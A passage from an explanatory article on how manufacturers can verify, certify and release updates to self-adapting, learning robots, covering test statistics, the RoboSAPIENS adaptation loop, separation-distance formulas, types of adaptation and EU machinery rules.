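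A manufacturer can save time by testing only what changed. Suppose an update affects the robot only on wet floors, where it spends 1% of its time. To keep the wet-floor contribution below one failure per million operating hours, the failure rate on wet floors has to be below one in 10,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate takes 30,000 hours on wet floors, or 30 hours for each of a thousand robots. But the manufacturer must first show that the update changes nothing on dry floors, which is easy if the wet-floor behaviour is a separate module and very hard if it is part of one large network.

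Manufacturers can address some of the risk without driving hours, for example with a proof that the robot stays under a speed limit or a bench test of its brakes. They can't simply let a learning robot drive until everyone trusts it, because that would take too many hours.

### Checking a change in advance

Engineers can look for failures instead of waiting for them. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) does this for a UR10e arm that replaces laptop screens. The arm uses a neural network to find the screws, and the method searches for the smallest disturbances that make the network fail. Engineers can then add these cases to the training data.

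An update can pass such tests because it is good or because the tests are weak. Mutation analysis helps engineers tell which by planting faults in the software and counting how many the tests catch. If the tests catch 15 of 20 planted faults, passing them justifies only moderate confidence in the next update. *UAMTERS* (2026) adapts this method to robots with learned components, where uncertainty in the network's outputs makes it harder to count the faults caught.

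Simulator results also need checking on hardware. *ROVER* (2025) compares a small TurtleBot3 robot's policy before and after verification and fine-tuning. The physical test used a course at 25% of the simulated scale and ran at half the speed. Both versions reached the goal. The revised one took a smoother path, though it turned more often than it had in simulation. The smoother path is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the robot would hit something.

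A manufacturer may also want to change a safety zone. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) considers a robot arm that stops when someone enters an inner zone and slows down in an outer one. Its speed there is a fraction of the normal speed:

s = (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀)

Here d is the distance to the person, d₀ is the edge of the inner zone and d₁ is the edge of the outer one. With edges at 0.5 m and 1.5 m, the robot moves at half speed when somebody stands 1 m away. The method records where people walk, proposes new zones and compares them with the old ones on cost, cycle time and use of space.

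This is a sensible way to make a change because the old zones stay in force until the comparison is done. But the recordings show where people walked when the old zones were in place. If the new zones are smaller, people may start walking closer to the arm, so someone should record their movements again after the change.

Some checks continue after release. In *Digital Twin Enabled Runtime Verification for Autonomous Mobile Robots under Uncertainty* (2024), a simulated copy of a mobile robot, called a digital twin, runs in the cloud and overrides the robot's commands if they are about to break a safety or performance rule. The gap between the robot's actual and expected speed shrank by up to 41%. A robot that depends on such a check also needs a way to respond safely if it loses its connection.

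### RoboSAPIENS step by step

RoboSAPIENS, the European project mentioned at the beginning, combines several of these checks in one loop. Larsen and colleagues describe how it should work when a robot that takes laptops apart meets a stubborn screw:

1. **Monitor.** Cameras and other sensors show that the screw isn't coming out.
2. **Analyse.** The software looks for the cause in the current readings and in records of earlier jobs.
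3. **Plan.** It proposes a different tool or a different force.
4. **Legitimate.** It tests the proposal in simulation against the requirements for safety and performance.
5. **Execute.** The robot carries out the approved plan, and the result goes into a shared store of knowledge.

If the check rejects a plan, the software can plan again, and people can update the system by hand. A separate "trustworthiness checker" next to the robot's controller monitors basic rules and checks whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. For example, the plan may have passed in a simulation where the laptop was firmly clamped. If the laptop has since come loose, the plan is no longer safe. Both checks still rely on the robot's own sensors, so a wrong reading can cause errors in both.

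The project also aims to remove the need for recertification when a robot's environment changes unpredictably. In Larsen and colleagues' diagram of today's practice, such a change leads to a new version and a new certification. Their diagram for RoboSAPIENS omits the new certification. Software alone can't achieve this, because a regulator would have to accept the robot's own check as a substitute, which is a much bigger step than getting the check to work in a laboratory.

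### What the project has tested so far

The published tests mostly cover individual steps. In *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins*, Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2025) tested the first two steps on data from a ship and an office robot. A neural network forecasts the next stretch of movement and then reconstructs its own forecast. If the reconstruction is poor, the situation is probably unfamiliar. The software also repeats the forecast with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much the results differ. A large difference means the forecast is uncertain.

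Given a random abnormal case and a random normal one, the detector gave the abnormal case the higher score up to 98% of the time for the ship and 96% for the office robot. The ship was a simulated ferry in wind, waves and currents. The office robot's disturbance was noise in its estimate of its own movement, a narrow sample of what can go wrong in an office.

The detector is meant to send uncertain cases to a person and let the robot adapt immediately in clear ones. For the office robot, it labelled 48.75% of cases as confidently normal and 51.25% as confidently abnormal, so no case would have gone to a person for review. Isaku and colleagues see this as possible overconfidence.

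*Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software* (Lu and Ali, 2024) examined the networks that detect stickers on laptops, since a mistake can damage the laptop's surface. This work and the screw tests cover what the robot sees, but not whether it changes its plan safely.

The complete loop has taken longer to build. *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels* (2025) generates routes that should force a ship to adapt, so that engineers can test the planning and approval steps. In July 2025, it said the project was still in an early phase of building the loop into its robots. A month later, according to *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), the mobile robot from PAL Robotics was still "planned to be equipped" with the loop.

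*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier stage, when engineers list what could go wrong. Sixteen practitioners from the four case studies tried a tool that uses a language model to suggest and classify uncertainties. They rated its usefulness at 3.75 out of 5 on average. The study didn't measure how many real hazards the tool found or missed.

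The Fraunhofer IFF, a research institute in Magdeburg, has gone furthest towards people and robots sharing a workspace. Its arm combines two established safety modes, which *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must be able to stop before it reaches the person. The distance it needs is

S = v_h · (T + v/a) + v · T + v²/2a + C

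If a person approaches at v_h = 1.6 m/s and the robot has a reaction time of T = 0.1 s, a deceleration of a = 5 m/s² and an allowance for measurement error of C = 0.1 m, an arm moving at v = 1 m/s needs 78 cm between itself and the person. At 0.5 m/s it needs about 50 cm, and when the person is 26 cm away it must already be standing still.

An arm that stops whenever someone is within 26 cm isn't much use for handing over a screwdriver. The second mode, power and force limiting, therefore allows contact at a speed that won't injure the person:

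v_max = F_max · √((1/m_r + 1/m_h)/k)

F_max is the highest permitted force on that part of the body, k is the body part's stiffness, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. Halving the permitted force halves the permitted speed if everything else stays the same.

According to the trade magazine All About Industries, a camera system tracks a person near the robot arm as a three-dimensional skeleton. The arm slows down near a hand and slows much more near a head. The software also checks whether the arm could trap someone against a fixed object. This could save a lot of time compared with using one low speed in every situation, but it makes recognising body parts part of the safety function, because the arm would move too fast if the system mistook a head for a hand.

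Fraunhofer IFF's January 2026 press release, *Reliable, Adaptable Robotics for Industry*, calls the findings promising and says that robots can change their strategy during a running process. It gives no failure rates, measured forces or number of trials, and further validation in real factories was still to come. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, on the EU's research website, gives the project's goal as "TRL4", which means validation in a laboratory on the usual nine-step scale of technology readiness. Even if the project met that goal, a good deal of work would remain before a factory could rely on the system.

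### Four types of adaptation

Whether a change needs new approval depends on what it can affect. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) sorts adaptations by their effect on the safety case, the evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its example is a water heater that adjusts its own controller and becomes dangerous if the water flowing out stays above 90 °C for more than two seconds.

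| Type | Effect on the safety case | Water heater example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, non-interference | None, because the adaptation can't affect safety functions | A separate monitor closes a valve and cuts the power if the water gets too hot |
| I, static assurance | None, because engineers have shown every option to be safe in all permitted conditions | The heater chooses among ten tested controller settings |
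| II, constrained assurance | The system adds the conditions under which the chosen option is safe | The heater picks an aggressive setting that is safe only with fast inflow below 2 °C |
| III, dynamic assurance | The system adds new evidence while it is in use | The heater changes its neural network and tests the new version in simulation |

In the Type II example, the heater first observes the inflow for a long time to make sure it is cold and fast. The safety case must also cover what happens if warmer water arrives later. In the Type III example, nobody can list all the possible networks beforehand, so some uncertainty remains even after the simulations. The heater therefore tracks warning signs during operation. If the water spends more than, say, 60 seconds of an hour within 5% of the limit, the heater goes into a safe state and resets its controller.

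The type doesn't depend on whether the system uses machine learning. A heater that learns which of ten tested settings saves the most energy is still Type I, because even its worst choice is safe. The six-legged robot with 13,000 ready-made gaits is not Type I. Its designers computed all the gaits in advance, but selected them for speed and never showed that each was safe.

The delivery robot that could only tighten its speed limit near walls comes closer to qualifying. It can choose from infinitely many limits, which Diemert and Weber allow, and all of them are at least as strict as the fixed rule. But the fixed rule is unsafe on wet floors, so the robot qualifies only if it isn't permitted to operate on them.

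Diemert and Weber suggest that regulators could use the types alongside existing risk levels. This seems useful because it focuses on what an update can do rather than on how sophisticated the software is. So far, the water heater is their only worked example, and they say they would probably just fit a separate monitor to a real one. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) reuses the types to look for hazards, and *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* proposes updating the safety cases of collaborative robots with data from operation. Neither paper says who would approve a safety case that the robot has rewritten.

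### What binds a manufacturer

The Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, is the EU law in force in October 2026. It doesn't mention machine learning, but it requires control systems that prevent hazardous situations, which may be very hard to demonstrate for a learned controller. Larsen and colleagues go too far in reading the directive as a ban on any robot with a learned element in its control system, because a manufacturer may still be able to show that such a robot meets this requirement.

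Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It explicitly covers systems with "self-evolving behaviour". If such a system uses machine learning to ensure a safety function, the manufacturer can't certify it alone and must have an independent body assess it. The manufacturer's risk assessment must also cover how the behaviour is meant to evolve after sale.

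Under the regulation, a self-evolving control system must also not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The machine must record data about safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year. It must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years.

The delivery robot's learned fear model probably isn't ensuring a safety function if it only suggests other routes and a fixed brake protects people at the stairs. It is ensuring one if it decides when to brake and there is no backup.

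Updates can also create new legal duties, because whoever makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's obligations. The regulation counts a digital change as substantial if the manufacturer didn't plan for it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. Manufacturers therefore have good reason to describe planned updates, and their limits, in the original assessment.

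The EU's AI Act is separate from the Machinery Regulation. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the omnibus postpones the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. That delay doesn't apply to the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving safety functions.

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. The first part of ISO 10218:2025 covers industrial robots, and the second covers complete robot installations. The standard also includes much of the earlier guidance on robots that work next to people. If the EU lists a standard as harmonised with the regulation, a manufacturer that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The manufacturer may instead prove safety in another way.

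Balancing robots don't fit the older standards well, because a humanoid that loses power falls over. ISO 25785-1, which was a working draft in 2025, is meant to set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. Designers can use a draft as guidance, but following it creates no legal presumption of safety.

### Freezing, separating or batching

The simplest option for a manufacturer is to freeze all learning at delivery. Every robot then runs the tested controller, and operating hours from the whole fleet can be pooled. The drawback is that the robots can't learn to correct a known weakness. If the caretaker switches to a slippery floor polish, every robot will misjudge its braking distance in the same way until someone changes the software or the polish. The robot's body also still changes after delivery, for example as its brakes wear.

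Another option is to let the robot learn only outside its safety functions, which enforce fixed limits like those described earlier. The robot then doesn't need a new approval each time it learns something, but the manufacturer has to prove that learning can't alter the safety functions. The robot also has to stay within their limits, even where experience suggests that it could safely go faster.

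Learning can make a robot less safe even when its protective layer is fixed, because the robot may come to rely on that layer more often. Suppose the fixed brake fails once in 10,000 times that the robot needs it. If the original policy needs it once every 1,000 hours, the brake fails when needed once in 10 million hours. If the robot then learns to drive fast and rely on the brake once an hour, the brake fails when needed once in 10,000 hours, a thousand times as often. A manufacturer that chooses this option should therefore limit how often the learned policy may trigger the protective layer, and treat a rise as a reason to stop the learning.

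The manufacturer can also collect experience from the fleet, train a new version centrally and release it in batches, testing each batch separately. All robots then run the same version, so their operating hours can be added together again. This takes time and test capacity, and a robot that slips may have to wait months for the improved policy, though it can drive more slowly in the meantime.

A gradual release limits the harm from a bad update but provides little evidence about rare failures. Ten robots running day and night for 30 days operate for a total of 7,200 hours. If the new version fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours on average, at least one such failure will almost certainly occur in that time. If it fails once in 100,000 hours, ten times the limit of one in a million hours, the chance of seeing a failure is only about 7%. The manufacturer should keep the old version ready and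 decide beforehand which warning signs will require going back to it, because people who have spent several months on an update are tempted to explain those signs away.
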